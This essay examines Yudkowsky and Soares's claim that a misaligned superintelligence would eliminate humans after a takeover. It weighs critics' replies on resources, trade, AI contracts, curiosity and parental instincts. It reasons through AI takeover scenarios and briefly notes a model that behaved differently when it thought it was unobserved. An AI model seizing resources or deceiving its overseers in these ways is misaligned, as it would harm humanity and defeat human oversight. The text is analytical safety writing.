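# Yudkowsky and Soares on why a misaligned superintelligence would not keep humans

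## The question, the book and the older argument about resources

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. A superintelligence is an AI much better than any human at every mental task that matters for getting things done. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, humanity will lose control of it and everyone will die.

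One part of that thesis can be judged separately from the rest. Suppose the AI has gained effectively all power over human affairs, which writers on the subject call a takeover. Would it keep any of us? Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would have no reason to, whether as workers, trading partners, pets or research subjects. A reader may doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, or that it could defeat us, and still want to know whether this answer is right. Several critics who take takeover seriously expect many people to survive it.

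The book takes up the question in its fifth chapter, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) outlines the argument leading up to it. Engineers train a modern AI rather than designing it part by part. They start with billions of random numbers and let an automated process adjust each one repeatedly until the outputs are good, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to growing a plant. This training rewards behaviour, so it shapes goals only indirectly. Evolution shaped human goals indirectly too. It favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and this left us with a liking for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. An AI that learned to win human approval could likewise end up with preferences that nobody chose. Such an AI is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from what its makers intended.

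Chapter 5, "Its Favorite Things", is about what would happen to people if a misaligned superintelligence existed. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer does not involve malice. They point out that most humans wish orangutans well, but humans still clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with other goals. Humans could matter to an AI in either way, so they might survive because they stay useful to it or because it cares about them in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against both possibilities. In the official online supplement to the chapter *Its Favorite Things*, they say their central points are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly.

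That division has an obvious gap, because an AI with no use for people and no feelings about them might ignore them, as people ignore most beetles. A much older argument about resources is meant to close this gap.

### Where the resource argument came from

The older argument's most famous sentence comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a chapter Yudkowsky wrote for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom and can copy itself. Such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill us unless the AI considered the effect on living things when choosing its plan. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky writes, "but you are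 made out of atoms which it can use for something else." He adds that the AI would be so fast that you would have lost before you finished thinking that you ought to act.

The line is older than 2008, the date it is usually given because Oxford University Press published the collection that year. The chapter's text is headed "Draft of August 31, 2006", and in it Yudkowsky reports finding no major works on the topic to cite as of January of that year. In the passage containing the line, he explains how people could die without anything meaning them harm. He writes only of what an AI "can" do, and does not show that a human body is worth the trouble of collecting.

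In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain "drives". He used the word to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and one of them is the drive to acquire resources.

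Omohundro's example is a chess robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008, argues that an intelligent system picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and that space, time, free energy and matter let it do better at almost any goal. It adds that a goal about chess gives no weight to harm to bystanders. In a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot seeks computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, so it breaks into computers and robs banks. It will also seek these resources early, since it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

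The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals are so widely useful that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. (Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims find that they had better do it.)

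Bostrom's list includes resources, and he thinks an AI could have reason to acquire them without limit. Much human accumulation is about status, but even an AI without rivals would have uses for more than the hardware needed to run its own mind. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into computers, backups and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than a planet. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use the rest of the cosmos to calculate how best to run that region and to guard it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking its count. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the AI would continue for as long as it had nothing better to do. Expansion would also take few resources to begin, because a single self-copying probe could start settling a large part of the observable universe.

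Bostrom adds two qualifications that later retellings tend to omit. An agent without such technology may find expansion a poor investment, and competition from agents of similar power complicates the argument. The paper addresses people in one footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats that remark and draws a larger conclusion from the two theses. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who criticizes the argument in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Bostrom as fearing that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom hedges most of this, as Gallow observes. Gallow also notes that Bostrom never formulates the argument carefully.

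### The argument in steps, and what the book adds

Bostrom's simplest example of the argument is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi, a goal that does not involve people.

1. Great intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could want only digits of pi.
2. This one is misaligned, and human survival is not among its final goals.
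3. More matter, energy, space and time mean more computers running for longer, and so more digits. The same resources would serve nearly any other goal.
4. Human bodies are resources of this kind, and so are the land, food and sunlight that keep them alive.
5. After a takeover, the AI can seize all of this at little cost or risk.
6. Leaving people alive therefore means fewer digits of pi.
7. So the AI will use what we are made of and what we live on, unless living humans are worth more to it than those resources.

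Step 6 is a claim about opportunity cost, which is what one gives up by using a resource one way rather than another. In an exchange that Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of several premises was false. One was that a paperclip-making AI does not hate you but incurs an opportunity cost for as long as you live. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *But why would the AI kill us?*, uses the same argument against the hope that an indifferent AI would leave us alone. It quotes the atoms sentence (slightly wrong, as "made of atoms") and points to the energy in the biosphere, which is why animals eat plants. Indifference would not protect us from an AI that wanted the resources we depend on. How much such an AI would give up by sparing the Earth is disputed.

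The 2025 book contributes its own argument on the "unless" in step 7. The older texts explain why an AI would want our matter and energy, but give much less attention to whether we might be worth more alive. Bostrom's paper allows that someone might arrange things so that the AI's best way to get its digits is to promote human welfare, but it warns about what happens when circumstances change and the AI expects more digits from destroying us than from cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would reach that point immediately or almost immediately. *Its Favorite Things* lists questions that the chapter itself answers, including whether humans would remain valuable as trading partners and why the AI would not leave us alone when the universe is so big.

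They reply that for a superintelligence to keep a person, doing so must be the best available use of the matter, energy and attention involved, not merely useful. Keeping people plainly fails this test for the pi machine, since a brain is very bad at calculating and the food that runs it could power something better. The second route requires concern for humans *in particular* for the same reason. If an AI merely liked something that humans happen to provide, it could look for a more efficient source.

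### Does "useful" mean "taken"?

Philosophers have criticized the inference from step 3 to step 7. Gallow argues that Bostrom conflates two claims, that resources would be valuable for an AI to have and that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow won't try to become one because the attempt would take more time than the wealth is worth. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to repurpose your atoms.

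Gallow then makes the point mathematically. Let D(W) be the strength of the AI's desire for a possible world W, and let P_A(W) be the probability of that world if the AI does A. The expected utility of A is the sum, over all worlds, of D(W) × P_A(W), and a rational AI picks the act with the highest sum. Since we know nothing about the AI's desires, Gallow draws them at random, assuming that every world has the same expected desirability, that the spread around that value is symmetrical, and that we can't infer how much the AI likes one world from how much it likes another. So for any two acts in a one-off decision, the AI is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. If it must choose between going on with pi and taking a break to repurpose humanity, the odds are even, given our ignorance of its desires. Gallow does find some biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards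 keeping one's present desires, and, in decisions with several stages, towards acts that allow more choices later. But these biases give the catastrophic conclusion weak support at best.

The theorem is sound, but it has less force against the book than it first appears to. The point of gathering resources is to spend them later, and a one-off decision has no later stage. Decisions with several stages are the ones that matter, and for those Gallow's own result gives Bostrom some support, though Gallow insists that having more choices is not the same as having more resources.

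The best reply starts from those longer decisions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) models an agent moving through a branching tree of choices and chance events, and values each position by the best expected result the agent can reach from it. He assumes only two things about the agent's goals, that no outcome is favoured in advance and that no set of preferences is ruled out. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this often predicts little. When one option opens up some outcomes and a second opens up others, nobody can say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants.

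Gallow's objection is weakest when absolute or near-absolute power is on offer, which is the situation Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If an agent can reach every outcome from some position, it can reach its favourite, so no other position can be worth more to it. A takeover is close to that case by definition. The milk example still stands, because an AI that took over the world first could not deliver the milk promptly. So the argument needs an AI with at least one goal that completing errands does not fully satisfy. That is a substantive assumption, though Bostrom's paperclip-counter suggests that fewer goals are ever completely finished than one would think. Tarsney defends only this one premise, and is unsure how much weight the wider case for catastrophe deserves.

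However, an AI with the power to do anything could also leave people alone. Thorstad (2026) raises the better objection here, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank because it values only chess. Thorstad argues that a case for catastrophe must show that AIs will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that misalignment alone does not show this. For example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

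Thorstad's evidence that real systems will be more like the green-tea AI is weaker. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing a superintelligence ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. But a system can know the right answer without having the goal behind it. One of the book's own examples, as AI Frontiers relates it, is an Anthropic model that imitated the behaviour its developers wanted and went back to its old behaviour when it believed nobody was watching. Thorstad does establish that the burden of proof is on those who make the resource argument. The argument gives an AI a reason to take everything, but that reason can be outweighed. If the AI places any value on the people in its way, proponents have to say how much value would be enough to stop it.

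## Humans as workers and trading partners

Yudkowsky and Soares compare human workers to horses. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they write that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. (They name no country. The figure fits Europe or the United States, but the worldwide fall was smaller.) A human collapse on that scale would be the worst event in history, and it happened to horses while there was still some farm work for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the decline would have gone further if people could also have bought an artificial horse that was cheaper to keep, more fun to ride and more affectionate. People keep most of the remaining horses because they like them, not because they need their work.

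Bostrom had made the comparison with horses earlier, in *Superintelligence*. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, because a horse still had to pull them. Later, cars and tractors did the work without horses. Most machines so far have been like the plough because they need people to run them, so we can infer little from the long rise in human wages about the effect of machines that don't need people.

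*AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the comparison between humans and horses, arguing that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can therefore specialise and trade with them. But horses were not perfect substitutes for lorries either, and lorries still replaced them. The post also accepts that people could be guaranteed work and still not have enough to eat.

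### The people who run the power plants

Today's AI depends on people to mine quartz, run chip factories and repair power lines. If it killed them all, it would soon stop running.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed the term *self-sufficient* for an AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The population includes the AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them. To keep running, the AIs would have to maintain and eventually replace everything they run on. To grow much, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power plants. Cotra points out that if AIs killed everyone before they could do all this, they would destroy themselves too.

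Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. They debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Much of their disagreement is about whether robots are limited by their physical hardware or by the AI that controls them.

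Lee thinks bodies matter a great deal. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee watched a simple delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere but still had not six years later. Lee also thinks workers have knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

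Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger problem than their bodies. Manufacturers already make at least thousands of humanoid robots, and better AI could get more out of them. Companies will train AIs on the unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest through reading and trial and error. It might even bypass humanoid robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but thinks it could take decades.

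None of this makes people safe from a takeover, because an AI could take control while it still needs them. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could hold power robustly while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Cotra and Lee discuss one arrangement in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Cotra guesses that the current AI population takes tens of millions of people to sustain. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors.

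So the objection mostly affects timing. An AI that depended on human workers would have a good reason to keep them alive, along with the people who grow their food. It would also have a good reason to build replacements, since workers need feeding and can refuse or sabotage their work. Once the replacements were ready, it would have no further use for the workers. If the delay lasted fifty years, though, many of today's adults would die of old age first, and the survivors would have fifty years to win back control. But Lee's estimate is based on how slowly people have made and deployed robots, and a superintelligence should be much faster.

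### Why we don't trade with ants

Even if the AI no longer needs us, it might still find us worth paying. People often dismiss this idea by saying that we don't trade with ants, but Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that they misunderstand why we don't.

Ants could do many jobs we would pay for, such as clearing pipes, mending cracks we can't reach and keeping other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and might work for $5. A colony of meat ants that strips a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which Grace thinks is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner would cost more. We can't get these services by force. We don't buy them because we can't tell ants what we want, and even if we could, ants may lack the concepts or memory to keep a bargain.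 Even "go over there and we won't kill you" would benefit both sides. An AI could talk to us, so it would not face this obstacle.

Grace is right that a large difference in power does not by itself rule out trade. But the ants in this story can do things that we can't, and Grace concedes that at some point this probably won't be true of humans and AI. Grace replies that the AI may become very powerful well before that point, which would leave us with various niche uses for a while, a delay similar to the one Cotra describes.

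### What comparative advantage shows

Economists' argument from comparative advantage is meant to work even if AI is better than us at everything. You have a comparative advantage in a task if you can do it at a lower opportunity cost than your trading partner, even if you are worse at every task. A standard example is an investor who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals.

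Suppose that in an hour a person can make 1 unit of good A or 1 unit of good B, while one of an AI's machines can make 1,000 A or 100 B. The machine gives up 10 A for each B it makes, and the person gives up only 1 A. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in B, and both sides gain if the AI gives the person anything between 1 A and 10 A for a B. The AI does best at the bottom of that range, where it gets a B for 1 A instead of giving up 10 A to make one. Since the person makes only one B an hour, the AI gains at most 9 A an hour from this trade.

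Now suppose that the land and energy that keep this person alive could run one more machine. If the AI takes those resources, it gets 1,000 A an hour. It would still gain if they could run only a hundredth of a machine, since that would yield 10 A an hour.

The theorem correctly shows that trade is better than no trade. It assumes that the partner keeps its resources, so it does not show that trade is better than taking them.

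Making the machines more productive doesn't make a person worth keeping. An hour of human work on B saves a hundredth of an hour of machine time, so a person can never be worth more than one percent of a machine, however valuable the machine's time becomes. If the machines also get better at making B, the percentage falls. The resources a person uses could quite likely run more than one percent of a machine, since crops store only about one percent of the sunlight that falls on them, while an ordinary solar panel converts about a fifth.

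Yudkowsky makes the same objection in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He starts with a case where the theorem works. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50 without trade. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, they need only 25 and 45. Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic but says it assumes that everyone's labour goes on existing, whereas it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on.

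Yudkowsky's human example is the European settlement of America, where Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than the land they lived on. The history supports his point, because the colonists took Native Americans' land despite trading with them for generations in goods such as furs and deerskins.

The essay also explains why having something to sell isn't enough. Suppose you hope to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. He must get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from it, and he must also be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. For people to support themselves by trade, they would have to produce more of what a superintelligence values from the sunlight and land they use than it could produce from the same resources. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

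Soares had put the point more starkly in 2023, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is partly a reply to Grace. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI stops trading with you once it can rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without payment. Soares says that we keep cows partly because we can't yet turn their parts into anything more useful to us, and that cow numbers may collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat. By the same argument, nobody would hire Grace's ants if we could build cheap robots of the same size. Soares doesn't estimate how capable the AI would have to be.

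An AI could also enslave people instead of trading with them or destroying them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that you don't have to compensate people if you can force them to produce what you want. In the worked example, forced labour raises the AI's gain from 9 A an hour to at most 10 A, less the cost of guards. That is still far below the 1,000 A from running another machine on the person's resources, so an AI that could do that would not keep slaves either.

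### If chips are the bottleneck

The example assumes that the person's land and energy could run another machine. If the AI has plenty of power but too few chips, it gains nothing by seizing a farm, so it is better off with the 9 A an hour.

The economist Noah Smith rests his case for human employment on this condition in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024). Smith accepts that AI may become better than us at every task. Suppose a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The computing power should go to engineering and the human should see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. Some readers reply that computing power will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that a richer world would also find more valuable uses for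 it, so the opportunity cost of using it on patients would not fall to zero.

That answer is correct, but it depends on the bottleneck being something people don't also need. Human brains don't use chips, but they do need energy. Smith warns that if more energy were enough to make more computing power, starving people to run more AI could make economic sense. He explains the fate of horses in the same way. Their comparative advantage was in pulling things, and their food was getting cheaper, but they needed city land for stables and human time for their care, and both had become more valuable for other purposes.

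Smith expects chips to stay scarce because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting production. This is good evidence about chip-making by humans, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because building a chip factory takes matter, energy and skilled work, and a superintelligence would have far more skill. The shortage could last for years, but it would have to last indefinitely to keep people useful.

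Even then, humans might get poor terms. According to Econlib, comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the benefits. After a takeover, an AI short of chips would have a reason to keep some people working, but no reason to pay them more than it cost to keep them alive. That outcome would be grim, but it would be an exception to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion.

Smith's essay mostly assumes that humans own the AI and collect its profits, and isn't about a takeover. Smith expects governments to step in if AI takes too much of the energy people need. When reposting the essay two years later, Smith called for laws limiting how much land and energy data centres can use. Such laws would protect people as long as somebody could enforce them against the AI.

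### Could contracts make peace pay?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein try to supply the enforcement. They argue that, to protect humans, the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can.

They begin with a game in which humans and an AI each choose to attack or ignore the other. Each side gets 3,000 points if both ignore and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

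Courts can enforce small bargains, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and a side that broke the deal would have to pay damages. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such deal is worth 3 points to each side, and the sides can keep making them as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking. A side that expects to be attacked still does best to attack, but if each trusts the other to trade, neither has a reason to attack.

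The model depends heavily on the AI being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very mild. If a point in the next round is worth δ times a point in this one, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. An AI any less patient would do better to attack, no matter how many deals lay ahead.

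A more serious problem is that the model counts victory as a one-time gain of fixed size, while the gains from trade continue forever. An AI that had seized our land and power plants could use them every hour from then on. In the worked example, that means 1,000 A an hour against 9 A. If the 5,000 points already include all those future hours, then the model assumes that trade with living people eventually adds up to more than their resources would yield without them, which is the claim in dispute.

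Salib and Goldstein use Smith's argument to show that human labour could stay valuable, but they agree that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also accept that an AI that could win a war with trivial losses would have little reason to trade. In their example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 percent from fighting and both can do better by making a deal. If the AI were 99 percent sure of winning and the war destroyed only 1 percent, it would expect about 98 percent and would accept no less in a bargain. If it were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, it would expect to get everything by fighting and would have no reason to bargain.

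Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. It would need cheap weapons that killed people, left everything else intact and worked too fast for the losers to burn their own crops. But the AI in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter is close to this, since it wins before anyone can react. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for an earlier period, when AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but not to be sure of winning, and it aims to make a takeover less attractive than the alternative. They would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves, because AIs that did either could become too powerful for the bargain to deter them.

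## Humans as pets, research subjects and historical records

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with no use for human workers would also have no need to keep people for enjoyment, for study, or as a memento of the planet it came from, because it could find a more efficient source of whatever they provided. Living, free humans are a tiny fraction of the things it could make from the same matter and energy, so they think it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans supplied the most amusement or data.

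Most cat owners grow attached to the cat they have and wouldn't swap it for a better one. An AI with that sort of attachment to existing people would be an exception to this argument.

### Pets

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would not make the best pets. An AI that wanted companions could design some that suited it better, and it would have reason to prefer them, just as a rider would have reason to prefer an artificial horse that was better than a real one.

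Owners also change the animals they keep. Over at least 14,000 years, people turned wolves into dogs, which are tamer and come in more convenient sizes. Breeders gave pugs flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Owners routinely neuter their pets. An AI that could edit genomes wouldn't need thousands of years to change humans as much as people have changed dogs.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, illustrates how this might look. It is fiction, so it is not evidence that this will happen. In the ending called "race", a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and its robots spread through the solar system. It also engineers human-like creatures that differ from us about as much as corgis differ from wolves. They sit in something like offices all day, watch reports of what the AI is doing and approve of everything.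 Their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives, and it is much more dependable than real people's approval would have been.

Wolves still exist, though, and some people work hard to protect them. The biologists who brought wolves back to Yellowstone National Park in 1995 wanted wild ones, not a more obedient breed. An AI could likewise keep us as we are if it valued us as we are. But that preference is far more specific than a liking for pets, and anyone who relies on it has to explain how the AI would acquire it.

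### Would a curious AI want to watch us?

Elon Musk has proposed a way to give an AI such a taste. When he launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity is going. Musk said he loves Mars but finds Earth much more interesting, because Mars is a bunch of rocks. He argued that killing everyone would gain the AI a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, and it would lose the chance to see how humans might evolve. People could exterminate chimpanzees too, he said, but have set up protected zones for them instead.

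Musk repeated the claim in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) reported in *马斯克发出惊人预言* that he said an AI curious about life and the universe might prefer to see humanity keep developing and settle other planets. He also thought it might have little interest in controlling us, since people don't generally go into forests to interfere with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares's orangutan example is the obvious reply, because the people who cleared the orangutans' forests had no interest in controlling the animals either.

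By December, Musk's comparison of humans to chimpanzees had become less reassuring. Asked about aliens in a podcast from the magazine *Tablet*, he guessed that they would find us too primitive to contact, like travellers who see an island of chimpanzees and sail on. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”*, also reports that he gave a different reason to keep humans. He sees us as a backup because we have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. That is a good reason for us to want humans kept, but an AI worried about its own reliability could store spare copies of itself.

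In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond in three steps to the hope that a superintelligence would keep humans because it was curious about them. They first doubt that it would be curious in the human sense. A chess program wins without feeling anything like a human player's drive to win, and an AI could test hypotheses and learn about the world without feeling anything like fascination. Such an AI would study humans only as long as the knowledge helped with its other goals.

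This is a fair point about an AI that nobody tried to make curious, but Musk wants to make one curious on purpose. To answer him, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on their claim that training doesn't reliably produce the goals its developers intend. Patel pressed Musk on the same weakness. Plenty of good physicists worked for the Soviet and Nazi regimes, so a mind can be rigorous about physics without being one you would want in power. And an AI rewarded for solving problems may learn to fool the people who check its answers. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier, since nobody can fool physics, but he granted that he was only talking about probabilities.

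Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if training did make an AI curious, it would find more interesting things to do with our matter and energy. They say it could build other minds to study or talk to, and that on almost any set of values, the most fascinating possible minds would not be human. Patel made the same point to Musk, saying that we may be more interesting than rocks but are not as interesting as whatever the AI could turn us into.

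Musk answered that an AI trying to understand the universe needs variety as well as numbers, and that one more identical robot adds almost nothing. He has a point. Suppose the first settlement of each kind gives the AI 100 units of interest, and each further settlement of that kind gives half as much as the last. An eighth robot settlement would then add less than 1 unit, while a first human settlement would add 100. The human settlement would still add more even if robots were ten times as interesting to begin with.

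But the AI could also start a settlement of some new third kind of mind, and then a fourth. So if the AI valued variety, humans would not have to be the most interesting minds possible, but they would still have to be among the most interesting ones it had room for. We do have one advantage over minds the AI might design, because our history happened without it and so could surprise it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that more interesting uses for our matter "inevitably" exist, but this seems too confident if the AI values variety and surprise.

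Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if humans did turn out to be the most fascinating thing possible, the outcome would likely be horrible. People's treatment of chimpanzees supports this argument. American laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV because they are so like us, and the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, did not stop supporting such work until 2015. It stopped partly out of concern for the animals and partly because scientists had found other methods, so even the chimpanzees' role as research subjects did not last.

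Some research requires leaving the subjects alone, as when a field biologist studies how a species lives undisturbed. An AI that took this approach to humans would come close to what Musk hopes for, but it would have no reason to cure a plague or stop a war, and might learn from watching either one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could, in principle, value everything people need to flourish in just the right way, but they think the other possibilities vastly outnumber that one.

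### Keeping the record without the people

An AI that found us interesting could also keep information about us instead of keeping us alive. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it preserving our brains in amber, or storing a file of how our atoms used to be arranged. They mostly expect it to just kill us, though they can't rule out that it would occasionally run emulations (computer simulations of particular people's brains, made from scans) in a controlled setting.

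As a research subject, a person stored as a digital file has advantages over a living one. The file needs no farmland and can't rebel. An experimenter can start the same emulation a thousand times from the same moment, change one thing each time and compare the results, which nobody can do with a living subject. Historians mostly work from records anyway, and today's language models have already learned from a large share of what people have written. The robots in *AI 2027* scan their victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival.

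A scan might miss a lot, however. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with only 302 neurons, and decades later they still couldn't reproduce all of its behaviour from the diagram. The diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or what chemicals are acting on it. Brain scans also leave out the body and most of what goes on between people. A curious AI can't know today which details it will want in a thousand years, so destroying the originals is a risk, and that gives it a reason to keep specimens. But it could do so by freezing some bodies and breeding a few thousand people in captivity, without sparing all eight billion.

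Whether a simulation could replace a whole civilization depends on what the AI wants to know. Small differences grow, so a simulated humanity would soon diverge from the real one, and the AI could not use it to learn what we would have done. If the AI wanted to know what civilizations like ours tend to do, ten thousand simulated histories would be more informative than one real one. It would need real people only if it cared how real human history turned out. Musk's AI might care about that, though by taking over it would already have interfered with the history it wanted to observe.

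Running such a simulation also takes energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and simulating every molecule in it would take enormously more. Emulations save energy only if a much simpler model of the brain behaves the same way, and nobody knows how simple the model can be. Keeping a file that the AI rarely opens avoids most of this energy use.

None of this technology exists yet for humans. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, and the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger. So an AI that took over soon, with technology like ours, could study human minds in action only by keeping some people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a superintelligence, which might not take long to develop the technology it lacked. The argument that a curious AI needs no living humans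 depends on inventions that may turn out harder than they look, but even without them the AI would need only a sample of us.

### Gratitude and maternal instincts

Another hope is that AI will treat us well because we made it. Musk expressed a version of this when he told Patel that he would remind xAI's model, "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy."

In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that looking after one's parents is unusual even among animals. Almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. Humans came to do so through a particular history in which large brains gave us long childhoods, grown children stayed with the family and helped raise their siblings, and grandparents passed on useful knowledge. People who kept their parents alive therefore tended to leave more descendants, but an AI has no siblings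 to raise or grandparents to learn from.

An AI learns from a huge amount of human writing, so it might pick up some of our attitudes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the connection between its preferences and ours to be tangential and strange. An AI encouraged to love its parents might end up caring about something that usually accompanies love. It might freeze us, keep us alive against our will, or give one last generation a modestly comfortable home but prevent them from having children. The AI could fully understand what we meant by love and still pursue its own version.

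Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that we build maternal instincts into AI, so that it would care about us even once it became more powerful than us. He said a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He didn't know how to do this technically but thought researchers should be working on it.

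This is a better model than gratitude, since parental care is common in nature and doesn't depend on the child being useful, but it is open to the same reply. A parent's instinct responds to cues, and something other than its child may provide those cues more strongly. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick begs so insistently, even though the chick has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. An AI whose maternal instinct differed slightly from the intended one could likewise prefer to care for something of its own design that satisfied the instinct better than humans do. Hinton's proposal avoids this only if engineers can tie the instinct specifically to humans, and he doesn't claim that anyone can do that yet.

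### Does the argument prove too much?

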